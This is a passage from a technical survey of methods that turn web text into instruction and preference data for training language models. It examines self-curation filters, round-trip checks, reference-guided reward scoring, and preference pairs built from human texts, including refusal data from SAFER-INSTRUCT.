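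Relevance is also a weak test, since even the loosely fitting prompts about World Cup qualification and a favourite snack would pass it. Köksal and colleagues found that most failures in their data came from very detailed texts, such as news articles. The instruction was relevant, but the text contained far more than the instruction required. A model trained on such pairs can learn to give long answers to simple questions.

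Li and colleagues used a stricter check, which they called self-curation. They trained a model on their 3,200 seed pairs and had it rate every generated pair from 1 to 5 on how well the text would serve as an AI assistant's answer. An answer gets a 1 if it is incomplete, off-topic or promotional, or looks like a forum post based on personal experience. It gets a 2 if it covers most of the request but doesn't address it directly, and a 3 if it is complete and helpful but reads like an excerpt from a blog or web page. Answers that seem to come from an assistant get a 4, or a 5 if they are also expert and have no irrelevant sentences.

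They trained a better model on the pairs that the first model had rated highly, then used it to rate all the pairs again. Of the 502,133 pairs, 195,043 scored at least 4, and only 41,821, about one in twelve, scored at least 4.5.

To test how much this selection mattered, Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different amounts of data and measured their win rates against text-davinci-003. In a test without the seed pairs, adding more uncurated data sometimes made the model worse. With curation, results improved steadily as the data grew, and the smaller set with the higher cut-off gave better results than the larger one. Training on the curated pairs alone worked no better than training on the same number of seed pairs, but training on both gave a large improvement.

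At first, the model was poor at identifying high-quality pairs. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and rated 50 of them (20%) as high quality. The table shows how well three models identified these 50. Precision is the share of a model's selected pairs that were high quality, and recall is the share of the 50 high-quality pairs that it selected. The win rates are for models trained on 100 of the selected pairs.

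| Judge | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on seed pairs only | 0.44 | 0.09 | 35.7% |
| Model from the next round | 0.52 | 0.44 | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 41.0% |

The first model found only four or five of the good pairs, and more than half of the pairs it selected were bad. This was still better than random selection, which would have a precision of 0.20. The win rates have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gain from the first round to the second could be due to chance.

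Curation made a large difference in Li and colleagues' experiments, while rating the texts made little difference in Tan and colleagues', probably because the text plays a different role in each. A supervised model copies the style, gaps and digressions of its training responses, including those of any bad texts that get through.

The two scales also give high scores to different material. On the scale that Li and colleagues used, the steak post would score at most 3, because its writer describes personal experience and gives an opinion. Tan and colleagues want the post for that opinion. A developer who used the stricter scale to select references for preference data would lose many of the posts with the clearest preferences.

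### Rating the instruction alone

Zhu and colleagues discarded the source text once they had an instruction, so they had less reason to check that the instruction fit the text. They scored each generated instruction on the same seven criteria they had used to choose their human seed instructions, giving one point for each criterion met, and discarded any instruction that scored below 3.

They chose this threshold because they considered three criteria fundamental: specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Instructions without these qualities tended to be unclear. They counted points instead of requiring all three, to be more tolerant. An instruction that fails all three can therefore still pass with points for creativity, domain knowledge and real-world relevance.

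The threshold of 3 removed only about 0.8% of the generated instructions, and nearly all of those removed had scored 0. Among the generated instructions, 44.9% met all seven criteria, compared with about 4% of the human instructions from which Zhu and colleagues took their seeds.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhu and colleagues asked for complex instructions and used seeds with full marks as examples. A high score mainly shows that the model did what they asked, not that its instructions are better than those people write. A short question from a real user can be perfectly clear while meeting only two or three of the criteria.

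Some evidence suggests that the criteria are useful for choosing training data. Llama 3 8B reached 16.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the 29,000 human instructions with full marks. Training on WildChat, a much larger collection of real conversations, gave 14.6%, and four other human datasets gave between 4.5% and 9.1%. However, Zhu and colleagues had replaced the original answers to their selected instructions, and the new answers may account for part of the difference.

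After applying the threshold, Zhu and colleagues grouped the instructions by topic with BERTopic, a program that finds clusters of similar texts. They then took the highest-scoring instructions from each topic to make a final set of one million. This step probably shaped the dataset more than the threshold did. It keeps a few common topics from dominating, but favours the most elaborate requests within each topic.

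### The round trip

The checks so far depend on a model's opinion of a text, a prompt or a pair. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, added a more practical test. They wanted training data for the humanities and social sciences, where few questions have a single correct answer. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A model infers an instruction from the source text.
2. The model answers the instruction without seeing the text.
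3. The model compares its answer with the text.

Peng and colleagues keep the pair only if the answer agrees with the text on the core content and key points, and the instruction covers the essential information without mentioning the source. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does all of this work. It gives a yes or no for each requirement, with a reason.

The model had already rated each text on 12 criteria, grouped into readability, applicability and "human touch", which includes emotion and literary variety. To be kept, a text needed a 5 for readability, at least a 4 for applicability and at least a 3 for human touch. The model then cleaned up the text and checked its own revision.

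Adding the round-trip check raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they trained, from 51.26 to 55.22. The average covers eight abilities, and the changes were very uneven:

| Ability | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 56.71 | 58.86 |
| Emotional perception | 46.02 | 51.28 |
| Social interaction | 58.97 | 65.86 |
| Instruction following | 38.67 | 38.67 |
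| World knowledge | 77.17 | 77.24 |
| Common sense | 78.37 | 77.77 |
| Long texts | 28.37 | 47.24 |
| Reading comprehension | 25.83 | 24.86 |

About 60% of the total gain comes from the tests with long texts. Training on the unchecked data lowered the base model's score of 46.24 on these tests, and the check prevented most of that drop. The other seven abilities gained 1.8 points on average. Instruction following did not change, though one might expect it to benefit most from better-matched instructions.

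A successful round trip is good evidence that the instruction determines the main content of the text. The test can therefore catch mismatches in scope that a relevance check misses. For example, the answerability filter might accept the question about the effects of diabetes paired with the email about flossing, because the email contains relevant information. The pair would fail the round trip, because a model's answer would cover far more than the email. A successful round trip can't show that the text is true, because a model with the same false belief as the writer will give a matching answer.

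The test also favours long instructions. In the notation of the previous section, it checks whether $p(y \mid x)$ is high, meaning that the instruction $x$ makes a text like $y$ likely. It does not measure $p(x)$, how common the instruction is. Every detail a model adds to an instruction rules out some other answers and makes a match more likely, even if no user would include it.

Take the post about the cats again. "How do I prepare two cats for a long train journey?" is a natural question with many good answers. Most of them would not mention leaving the carriers open in the living room for a month, so the pair would probably fail. The following instruction would almost certainly pass:

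> Write an informal first-person post of about 90 words about taking two cats from Leeds to Lyon by train. Explain that the vet advised against sedatives, that you left the carriers open in the living room for a month and fed the cats in them, and that you would leave the big litter tray at home next time.

Anyone who could write such a detailed instruction would not need the answer. Peng and colleagues encourage this detail before the check begins by requiring each instruction to state the text's field, genre and length, summarise its key points, and describe its structure and narrative voice. They also tell the model to be concise, but an instruction that leaves out key points is more likely to fail the comparison.

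This is tolerable for supervised training, since it still trains the model to write to a detailed brief. It is a bigger problem for preference pairs, because the long instruction already contains the vet's advice and the owner's solution. Every competent answer will therefore agree with the post, and the source text will do little to help rank them. The problem is worst for unusual opinions, which a model is unlikely to produce from a short question. They pass the round trip mainly when the instruction states them.

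### What checks on single items miss

These checks assess each item separately, so they don't ensure that a set is varied. Ten thousand questions about travelling with cats could all be clear, answerable and well matched to their sources, but the set would be useless for teaching a model about anything else. Strict filters can even make a set narrower, because they apply the same standard to every item and remove the unusual ones. Köksal and colleagues used clusters and Zhu and colleagues used topics to address this problem, but these methods select among items and don't test their quality.

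The checks also provide little evidence that anyone would ask the question. The closest criterion is real-world relevance, but it concerns an instruction's subject and depends on a model's guess. A traveller might well type "Do cats need a passport for France?" The question is specific, factual and practical, so it would probably pass the threshold of 3. But it needs no creativity or complex reasoning, so if only the highest-scoring instructions on pet travel were kept, the nurse's request for a week-by-week training plan would be chosen over it.

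## How can the source text help to rank a model's answers?

Once a prompt has passed the filters, the policy model answers it several times and a reward model ranks the answers. In ordinary scoring, the reward model reads only the prompt and one answer at a time. In PUGC, their method for finding preferences in user-generated content, Tan and colleagues also give it the source text. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ one of the answers and $d$ the source text, the answer's score $s_i$ is

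$$s_i = r(x, y_i) \;\; \text{(ordinary scoring)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_i = r(x, y_i, d) \;\; \text{(reference-guided scoring)}$$

Either way, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. The policy model isn't given the source text when it writes the answers or trains on the pair, so the text can affect training only by supplying the prompt and by changing which two answers form the pair.

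### Sampling and scoring

The answers can only be ranked if they differ, so Tan and colleagues draw each token at random from the policy model's probabilities. To keep the draw sensible, they use a temperature of 0.8, which makes the likely tokens somewhat likelier, and nucleus sampling, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together have 95% of the probability.

The policy model writes all the answers, so the source text can only help to rank answers the model already tends to write. If every answer to the steak question recommends a pan, a post in favour of grilling can't produce a preference pair in which the preferred answer recommends the grill.

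The reward model is the seven-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, an open language model that Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built to evaluate other models' responses. They trained one model to score single responses and another to choose between two, then merged the models' weights. To score a response, Prometheus 2 takes an instruction, the response, a reference answer and a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. It writes a short assessment, then the score.

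On FLASK, a benchmark that includes human scores, Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.545 with people's. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is the same size, reached 0.377, and a version of GPT-4 reached 0.679. Prometheus 2 is therefore a reasonable judge for its size, but its scores often differ from people's.

A single score from 1 to 5 is also coarse and can change between runs. Tan and colleagues therefore have the model judge each answer eight times and average the scores. They break ties by choosing the shortest of the highest-scoring answers and rejecting the longest of the lowest-scoring ones. This works against preference training's tendency to make answers longer.

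### A worked example

This example uses the earlier question about whether to ask the vet for sedatives before a train journey with two cats or get the cats used to their carriers first. The answers and scores below are invented.

| Answer | Words | Average score without the post | Average score with the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spend several weeks on carrier training, and ask the vet before considering sedatives | 120 | 4.00 | 4.75 |
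| B: ask the vet for a sedative and try a dose at home first | 110 | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| C: a long list of travel tips that treats both options as equally good | 310 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| D: two sentences in favour of carrier training | 40 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

Without the post, B and C tie for the highest score. B becomes the chosen response because it is shorter, and D becomes the rejected response. With the post, A becomes the chosen response, and B, the answer in favour of sedatives, becomes the rejected one.

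Averaging helps to separate close answers. With the post, B's eight scores might be 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and D's might be 3, 4, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 and 3. A single judgment would often give both answers a 3, and the choice of which to reject would then depend on their lengths. B's average is half a point lower.

The judge could have several reasons for lowering B's score. The post mentions a vet's advice against sedatives, a month of preparation and a journey during which both cats slept. It also implies that the owner would do the same again. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the judge relied on the advice, the outcome or the owner's opinion.

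### Does the text make the judge more accurate?

Tan and colleagues tested whether Prometheus 2 agrees more with other judges when it sees the source text. The policy model wrote pairs of answers to generated prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and Tan and colleagues kept the 202 pairs for which it made the same choice both times. In a second test, they used 191 pairs on which two graduate students agreed. Prometheus 2 scored the answers with and without the source text.

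With eight judgments per answer, the results were as follows:

| Compared with | Source text | Same choice | Tie | Opposite choice | Agreement, ties as misses | Agreement, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students (191 pairs) | No | 109 | 24 | 58 | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| Two students (191 pairs) | Yes | 124 | 16 | 51 | 64.9% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (202 pairs) | No | 97 | 29 | 76 | 48.0% | 55.2% |
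| GPT-4 Turbo (202 pairs) | Yes | 125 | 15 | 62 | 61.9% | 65.6% |

The counts in the table come from the two agreement rates that Tan and colleagues published for each test. Their figures only make sense if the lower rate counts ties as misses, although they describe it as ignoring ties. For example, with one judgment per answer and no source text, the two rates for the students' pairs were 0.298 and 0.550. If 0.298 were the agreement on untied pairs, counting each tie as half a match could not raise the rate above 0.5.

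If ties are left out, the source text raised agreement with the students from 65% to 71%, and agreement with GPT-4 Turbo from 56% to 67%. The larger gain was with GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge for AlpacaEval 2, so the benchmark may slightly overstate the method's performance.

Repeated judging mattered at least as much as the source text. With one judgment per answer and no text, half of the students' pairs ended in a tie. Using eight judgments per answer reduced ties to 13% and raised agreement from 55.0% to 63.4%, counting each tie as half. Adding the text raised agreement by a further 5.7 points.

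These samples are small, so each agreement rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gain against GPT-4 Turbo, counting ties as half, varied from 1.8 points with three judgments to 10.4 with eight. The source text helped at every number of judgments in both tests, but all of these comparisons reuse the same answers. The text probably improves the ranking, but these tests can't measure precisely by how much.

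The size of the human study is also unclear. Tan and colleagues report that the students annotated 400 pairs and agreed on 191. If there were 400 different pairs, the students agreed on fewer than half, which is no better than chance with two options. If 400 is the total number of judgments, two for each of about 200 pairs, they agreed on nearly all of the pairs.

### A preference, or only information?

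Tan and colleagues argue that the source text contains its writer's implicit preferences, and that the reward model learns them. "Preference" could mean the writer's own taste, such as liking a pan better than a grill, or what most people want from an answer, such as accuracy and useful detail. Even a text whose writer has no opinion can help a judge recognise the kind of answer most people want.

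The agreement tests fit the general sense better. GPT-4 Turbo saw only the prompt and the two answers, so it had no information about what the writer of the source text liked. If the text had led Prometheus 2 to favour unusual personal tastes, the two models should have agreed less often. The rise in agreement suggests that the text supplied facts that a large model has already learned but a small one has not. Agreement could also have risen because most writers have ordinary tastes, which match GPT-4 Turbo's choices.

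The win rate dropped to 16.74% when random texts were used as references, which is strong evidence that the reference has to be relevant. But a random text lacks both the facts and the opinions that bear on the question, so we can't tell from the drop whether the judge was using the facts or the opinions.

In their request to the judge, Prometheus 2, Tan and colleagues describe the source text as "a reference document that contains relevant information". They ask for a score based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They do not ask the judge to find out what the text's writer prefers or to reward answers that share that preference.

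The rubric even penalizes personal opinions. It is very similar to the scale that Li and colleagues used to select web texts as training responses, so answers that read like a blog or forum post score lower. An impersonal answer such as "A cast-iron pan gives the most even crust" can still express the writer's preference, but the rubric gives the judge no particular reason to prefer it to an equally clear answer about grilling.

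### What the published pairs contain

The published examples contain little of their writers' opinions. For the article about the future of journalism, Tan and colleagues say the chosen response reflects implicit preferences because it covers digital subscriptions, social media and video, but the rejected response also covers all three.

The clearest difference is that the chosen response supports six of its seven points with figures attributed to organisations such as PwC and Pew Research Center, while the rejected response has ten points and no such figures. The article doesn't contain these figures, so the judge could not have used it to check them. The judge may simply have rewarded the extra detail, as the rubric asks.

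Both responses conflict with the article on one point. Its writer expects readers to become more interested in news from other countries, but both responses predict growth in local news. The rejected response also predicts a move away from international news, which could have lowered its score. If so, the article did help to rank the responses, but by providing claims about the industry rather than evidence of anyone's taste.

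The pair based on the review of *The Goldfinch* is a better test, because the reviewer has firm opinions. She objects to the novel's adverbs, its clichés and the amount of drug use. The two responses begin with the same sentence and have nearly the same headings, including sensory details, figurative language and complex characters. Neither mentions adverbs, clichés or drug use. The generated prompt doesn't name the novel, so nothing in it would lead the policy model to discuss these things, and the judge couldn't rank one response higher for agreeing with the reviewer about them.

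### What counts as user-generated content?

The make-up of the corpus also limits how much personal preference it can contain. For their main experiments, Tan and colleagues sampled from six parts of Dolma, not all of which are UGC in the usual sense:

- *cc_en_head*, general English web pages
- *megawika*, encyclopaedic text
- *stackexchange*, questions and answers
- *open_web_math*, web pages on mathematics
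- *starcoder*, program code
- *tulu_flan*, a collection of instructions with responses

Answers on Stack Exchange often explain why one solution is better than another, and general web pages include many blogs and reviews. Encyclopaedias try to keep their writers' opinions out. Code reflects a programmer's choices but usually contains little discussion of the alternatives.

*tulu_flan* is the oddest choice, because instruction inference is supposed to make instructions from text that has none. Tan and colleagues list FLAN, its source, among human-annotated datasets for instruction following. Including *tulu_flan* weakens the claim that all the preference data come from unlabelled text.

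The quality ratings don't correct for this, because an encyclopaedia article can easily get a high rating. Tan and colleagues trained a separate model on Goodreads reviews, which are much closer to what most people would call user-generated content.

### How to separate opinion from fact

A better experiment would change the opinion in a text while keeping the facts the same. Researchers could collect posts that express a clear preference, generate one prompt from each, and sample one fixed set of answers per prompt. They would then have the judge score the answers with five different references:

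1. the original post
2. the same post without its opinion
3. the same post with the opposite opinion
4. the opinion alone, without facts or reasons
5. an encyclopaedia article on the same subject

If the judge uses the writer's opinion, the third version should reverse many of the pairs. The third version of the steak post, for example, would keep the remarks about char and crust but conclude that grilling is better. If the judge uses only the information, the first three versions should produce nearly the same pairs, and the encyclopaedia article might work equally well.

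The researchers could also train a model on each set of pairs. AlpacaEval 2 would be a poor way to compare these models, because its judge has no information about which writer's taste a model was meant to learn. A better test would be to show the original writers pairs of answers and ask which they prefer.

The edits would be difficult to make. "Grilling doesn't give me the same even crust" is both an observation and a reason to prefer the pan. Removing it would lose information, but leaving it in might still reveal the writer's opinion. The clearest cases would be questions where people agree on the facts but choose differently. Tan and colleagues report no tests that make this comparison.

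Even a judge that followed each writer's taste would not teach the policy model to serve different tastes. The prompt asks how to cook a steak and doesn't identify the writer. Suppose that 60 of 100 posts prefer the pan and 40 prefer the grill, and that all of them lead to the same question and the same two answers. The training data then contain the same pair in both orders. In the notation of the first section, the DPO loss is lowest when

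$$\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log \rho(x, y_{\text{pan}}) - \log \rho(x, y_{\text{grill}})\big)\Big) = 0.6$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the pan answer over the grill answer by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that started equally likely to give either answer would then recommend the pan about 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well before this point, and real prompts and answers differ from one post to the next. But the calculation shows how a modest majority among the writers could lead the model to recommend the pan almost every time.

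### Why the judge needs to know how to use a reference

Most reward models learn from prompts and responses alone. If a developer adds a long web text to the input, such a model may treat it as part of the user's request. Tan and colleagues tried this with Skywork, a reward model that does well on standard tests, and the text helped it much less than Prometheus 2. They think this is because Prometheus 2 was trained with reference answers throughout.

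Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, used GPT-4 to generate the training data. They wrote 50 rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5. It also wrote a second response worth a 5 as the reference answer. A model trained on the resulting 100,000 examples learns to compare a response with a very good answer, so it doesn't have to work out the answer itself.

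A web text differs from the references in the training data, which were complete answers to the instruction, written in the style of an assistant and designed to deserve full marks. The post about the cats addresses the question only in passing, and it would score low as an answer under Tan and colleagues' rubric. A judge that has learned to reward similarity to the reference could therefore penalise an answer for including correct advice that the post leaves out. Calling the text a reference document instead of a reference answer may reduce this problem, but the training data had no documents of this kind.

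More recent work suggests that a judge can also learn from clear instructions how to use a reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better answer in pairs from five datasets with human judgments. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the references.

| What the judges received | Average agreement with people |
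|---|---|
| A basic request, no reference | 72.3% |
| An improved request, no reference | 73.7% |
| A reference with little guidance | 74.0% |
| A reference with detailed guidance | 79.1% |

In the detailed guidance, Shi and colleagues tell the judge to check facts against the reference and consider how closely each answer matches it. The weaker judges benefited most. Compared with the improved request, the reference and guidance raised agreement from 61.2% to 69.6% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. This supports the idea that a reference mainly supplies knowledge, since a strong judge needs it less.

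Shi and colleagues then made preference pairs for 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using references written by DeepSeek-V3, another strong model. They trained Llama 3 8B to reproduce the references, had it write five new answers to each prompt, and used the same model to judge the answers in pairs. After DPO, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 73.1% when they gave the judge the references and 67.5% when they did not. Ranking the answers by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases they share with the reference, gave 56.4%. A good answer can use quite different words from the reference, and a web post about cats will probably share even fewer words with a good answer than a model-written reference would.

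The gains from references were largest in coding and mathematics, where facts and correct steps matter most. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were smaller on creative tasks.

These methods would need changes to work with web texts. Shi and colleagues tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which makes sense when the reference is a complete answer but not when it is a post about a single journey. One option is to turn the reference into a rubric first. Shi and colleagues mention recent work in which researchers use reference answers to write scoring criteria. For the post about the cats, a developer could list "recommends weeks of carrier training" and "advises against sedatives" as separate criteria, then decide which should apply to other people's cats.

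The 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3 cost about 40 US dollars. If a judge mainly needs correct information, model-written references are a cheap alternative to web texts, and they answer the whole question. The stronger reason to use a post is that it contains its writer's experience and opinion, but Tan and colleagues' results don't show whether the judge uses them.

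## Can the source text itself be one of the answers?

Tan and colleagues use the source text only to rank the policy model's answers. The text can also be one of the two answers in the preference pair. The developer then has to generate only one answer, and the model trains on something a person wrote. But it is hard to decide whether the text should be the preferred answer or the rejected one. As an answer to a question about sedatives for cats, the post about the train journey could be the better one because its writer made the trip, or the worse one because it digresses about the litter tray.

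### Harmful text as the rejected answer

The choice is easiest when the text is plainly a bad answer. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) builds preference pairs that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Such pairs need a harmful answer on the rejected side, and strong models usually refuse to write one, so *SAFER-INSTRUCT* uses harmful text already on the web. This text consists of hate speech, sexual stories, posts about self-harm, and tips for illegal or unethical acts, much of it from Reddit and Twitter.

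A backward model then inferred a request that each text would answer. Shi and colleagues trained this model, a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. GPT-4 judged whether each request was safe to answer, and they kept only the unsafe ones. GPT-4 also wrote the chosen answer and checked it, and they discarded the pair if the answer failed the check. In a second version of the dataset, the chosen answer is always "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

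Of 22,217 texts, 10,254 became preference pairs. The share was 65% for hate speech and 28% for self-harm. One of the researchers reviewed 200 pairs and found 96% of them valid in every part. In all 200 pairs, the rejected text was an inappropriate reply.

A model trained only on these pairs might learn to refuse everything. Shi and colleagues therefore used 9,000 pairs, half of them with ordinary requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset. In that half, the chosen answer comes from the dataset, and the rejected one is a random safe reply to some harmful request, often a refusal. Because refusals are chosen in one half of the data and rejected in the other, the model has to use the prompt to decide whether to refuse. The harmful web texts appear only as rejected answers.

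They trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, first on the chosen answers and then with DPO. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged safe on 300 prompts from each of three sets, and the MT-Bench score out of 10. Beaver is a version of Alpaca that other researchers trained on human-labelled safety data.

| Model | Anthropic's prompts | BeaverTails prompts | Held-out Safer-Instruct prompts | MT-Bench |
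|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 | 4.43 |
| Alpaca with Anthropic's human-labelled pairs | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 | 3.03 |
| Beaver | 96.3 | 87.7 | 25.7 | 4.55 |
| Alpaca with Safer-Instruct, answers by GPT-4 | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 4.78 |
| Alpaca with Safer-Instruct, fixed refusal | 94.7 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4 | 99.3 | 100 | 59.7 | 8.99 |

The version with GPT-4's answers scores far higher than Beaver on average, but nearly all of its lead comes from its own held-out prompts. On the other two sets, both models average about 92%. GPT-4's low score on the held-out prompts is odd, because Shi and colleagues kept only pairs for which GPT-4 judged its own answer safe. They may not have applied that filter to the held-out prompts, or GPT-4's replies may vary a lot between attempts.

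Training on the fixed refusal produced the safest model, but a model can learn from those pairs only when to refuse, not how to refuse well. That may be enough for many harmful requests. But some of the self-harm posts come from people describing their own intentions, and a one-line refusal is a poor reply to them, even if a judge counts it as safe. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that bare refusals give users no guidance.

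### An essay and its imitation

Most web text is neither harmful nor obviously better than a model's answer. *BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary texts in the humanities and social sciences, where people judge quality more than correctness. It selects texts with the same 12 criteria and cut-offs as *HSS-Synth*, and uses Qwen3-30B-A3B to remove menus, advertisements and other clutter without paraphrasing the rest.

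As in *HSS-Synth*, the model then writes an instruction detailed enough to reproduce the text. The instruction also describes the original author's likely stance and tone so that the model can imitate them. The same model follows this instruction to write its own version, and a round-trip check removes cases in which the two texts disagree on the main content. Each remaining instruction has two answers, the cleaned source text and the model's imitation.

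One published example starts from a review of a recital by the pianist Nicolas Hodges. The instruction asks for an essay of about 424 tokens on how a pianist balances "hypnotic repetition with dynamic nuance" in works by Lachenmann and Schumann. The model's version is 593 tokens. It names Hodges and repeats the reviewer's description of his fingers "caressing" the notes, though neither the name nor that word appears in the instruction. Unless the printed instruction is incomplete, the model probably had some access to the review when it wrote its answer. In that case, the round trip would be much easier to pass, and the pair would compare a review with a loose paraphrase of it.

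Peng and colleagues compare three ways to turn these texts into preference pairs:

- **H-MPO**, short for human-model preference optimization, always makes the source text the chosen answer and the model's version the rejected one.
- **RubricPO** has the model score both texts on the 12 criteria, for a total of up to 60 points. The higher-scoring text becomes the chosen answer.
- **BridgePO** keeps the higher-scoring text as the chosen answer and makes a weaker version of it for the rejected one. The model simplifies the text so that it has less literary variety, emotion, depth and originality, while keeping it readable and accurate. They discard weakened versions whose scores are too far from the original's.

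All three use the DPO loss. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 210,000 samples and tested it on 17 benchmarks. The human-preference tests cover emotion, role-play, writing and social understanding. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Training data | All tests | Human-preference tests | Knowledge tests | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
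| None | 60.70 | 62.04 | 59.61 | 50.00 |
| H-MPO | 60.40 | 60.53 | 60.29 | 50.18 |
| RubricPO | 61.93 | 63.54 | 60.61 | 51.80 |
| BridgePO | 63.05 | 65.35 | 61.17 | 53.80 |

Preferring the human text every time made the model slightly worse overall. Scores fell most on the subjects where human writing might seem most useful, from 64.1 to 56.5 on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, and from 58.7 to 55.1 on a creative-writing test. BridgePO had the best average of the datasets compared, ahead of SynthQuestions at 62.39 and UltraFeedback at 61.37. When three annotators compared answers to 120 prompts, BridgePO won 50% of the comparisons against a rival method's model, tied 19% and lost 31%.

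### Quality or authorship?

H-MPO's poor results fit an objection to pairing a human text with a model's answer. The two differ in vocabulary, layout, length and tone as well as quality. If the human text is always the preferred answer, a model can satisfy the training objective by learning to recognise whether a human or a model wrote each answer, without learning what makes one better.

The DPO loss makes this worse, because its training steps shrink as the policy separates a pair more clearly. The size of each step is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where the margin $m$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss. At the start $m = 0$ and this factor is 0.5. If the model learns to raise the probability of anything that reads like a web page, and this alone brings the margin to 3, the factor falls to 0.047. Each pair then has less than a tenth of its original effect, so the model learns little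 from it about the argument or the prose.

Peng and colleagues found that the loss fell faster with H-MPO than with RubricPO, and they conclude that the model was using superficial signs of the source. A fast fall suggests that the pairs are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't show which difference the model used. That difference could be style, length, leftover clutter from web pages or even real quality.

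Wrong labels could also explain the result. The model's versions scored higher than the source texts in 77.6% of cases, the same in 6.6% and lower in 15.7%. By this measure, H-MPO trained the policy to prefer the worse text about three-quarters of the time, which could lower the policy's scores even if it did not use authorship as a cue.

Peng and colleagues raise the possibility that the scores are unfair to the human texts, since the model that assigned them also wrote the competing versions. They had 20 people rate more than 400 documents on the same criteria, and the model agreed with the majority rating 86% of the time. However, the model wrote all of these documents, so the check doesn't show whether it favours its own writing over a person's.

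In RubricPO's pairs, authorship still predicts which text is preferred. Excluding ties, a policy that always preferred the model's version would order about 83% of the pairs correctly, and only the remaining 17% or so discourage this shortcut. RubricPO therefore still rewards a preference for model-like writing, while H-MPO rewards a preference for web-like writing. RubricPO's better results can't show that the policy learned about quality rather than authorship.

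In most BridgePO pairs, the same model wrote both answers, because its version usually scored higher than the human text and the model then weakened that version to make the rejected answer. The policy can use authorship to tell the answers apart only in the minority of pairs that start from a human text. But the rejected answer is always a simplification, so the policy may also learn the shortcut of preferring ornate and emotional writing, even where a user wants a plain answer.

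Two variants of BridgePO help to separate these effects. In one, Peng and colleagues always weakened the model's version, so both answers came from a model, and the average score was 61.67. In the other, they always weakened the source text, so the preferred answer was always a person's text and the rejected one a model's rewriting of it. This variant averaged 61.30, which was 0.9 points better than H-MPO and also better than no training, although authorship predicts the label perfectly in both this variant and H-MPO. Preference data can therefore still improve a model when authorship predicts the label perfectly. The rejected text in this variant stays close to the original, so authorship may be harder to detect, and the label is more likely to be right.

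BridgePO scored 1.4 points higher than the first variant, a gap that is harder to explain because most of their pairs should be the same. Peng and colleagues attribute it to choosing the better text before weakening it. They averaged repeated evaluations on the tests that use a judge, but report one overall result for each dataset, so it isn't clear how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

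### One text, two instructions

Another way to keep authorship from distinguishing the two answers in a preference pair is to use the same text for both. In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) keep a human text fixed and change the instruction. They wanted models to write several thousand words while meeting many requirements, and people find it slow and difficult to compare two texts of that length. Language models were poor substitutes for human judges. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three annotators only 39% of the time when judging whether long texts met particular requirements.

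They took 20,000 texts from fan fiction, books and web pages, each 2,048 to 5,024 words long. GPT-4 Turbo inferred an instruction for each text, with a main goal and about ten constraints on content and style. Annotators checked 30 of the instructions against their texts, which fully met 87% of the constraints and partly met the rest. GPT-4 Turbo then made a corrupted copy of each instruction, keeping the goal but changing every constraint slightly so that the text no longer met it. For the post about the cats, the correct instruction might require a vet who advises against sedatives, and the corrupted one a vet who recommends them.

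A DPO pair contains one prompt and two responses, so it can't represent this contrast. Pham and colleagues adapted ORPO, a method that combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training and needs no reference model. If $y$ is the text, $x_w$ the correct instruction and $x_l$ the corrupted one, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{I-ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

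$P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the instruction $x$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual supervised loss, which trains the model to reproduce the text, and $\lambda = 0.4$ weights the contrast. In ordinary ORPO, the fraction compares two responses to one instruction.

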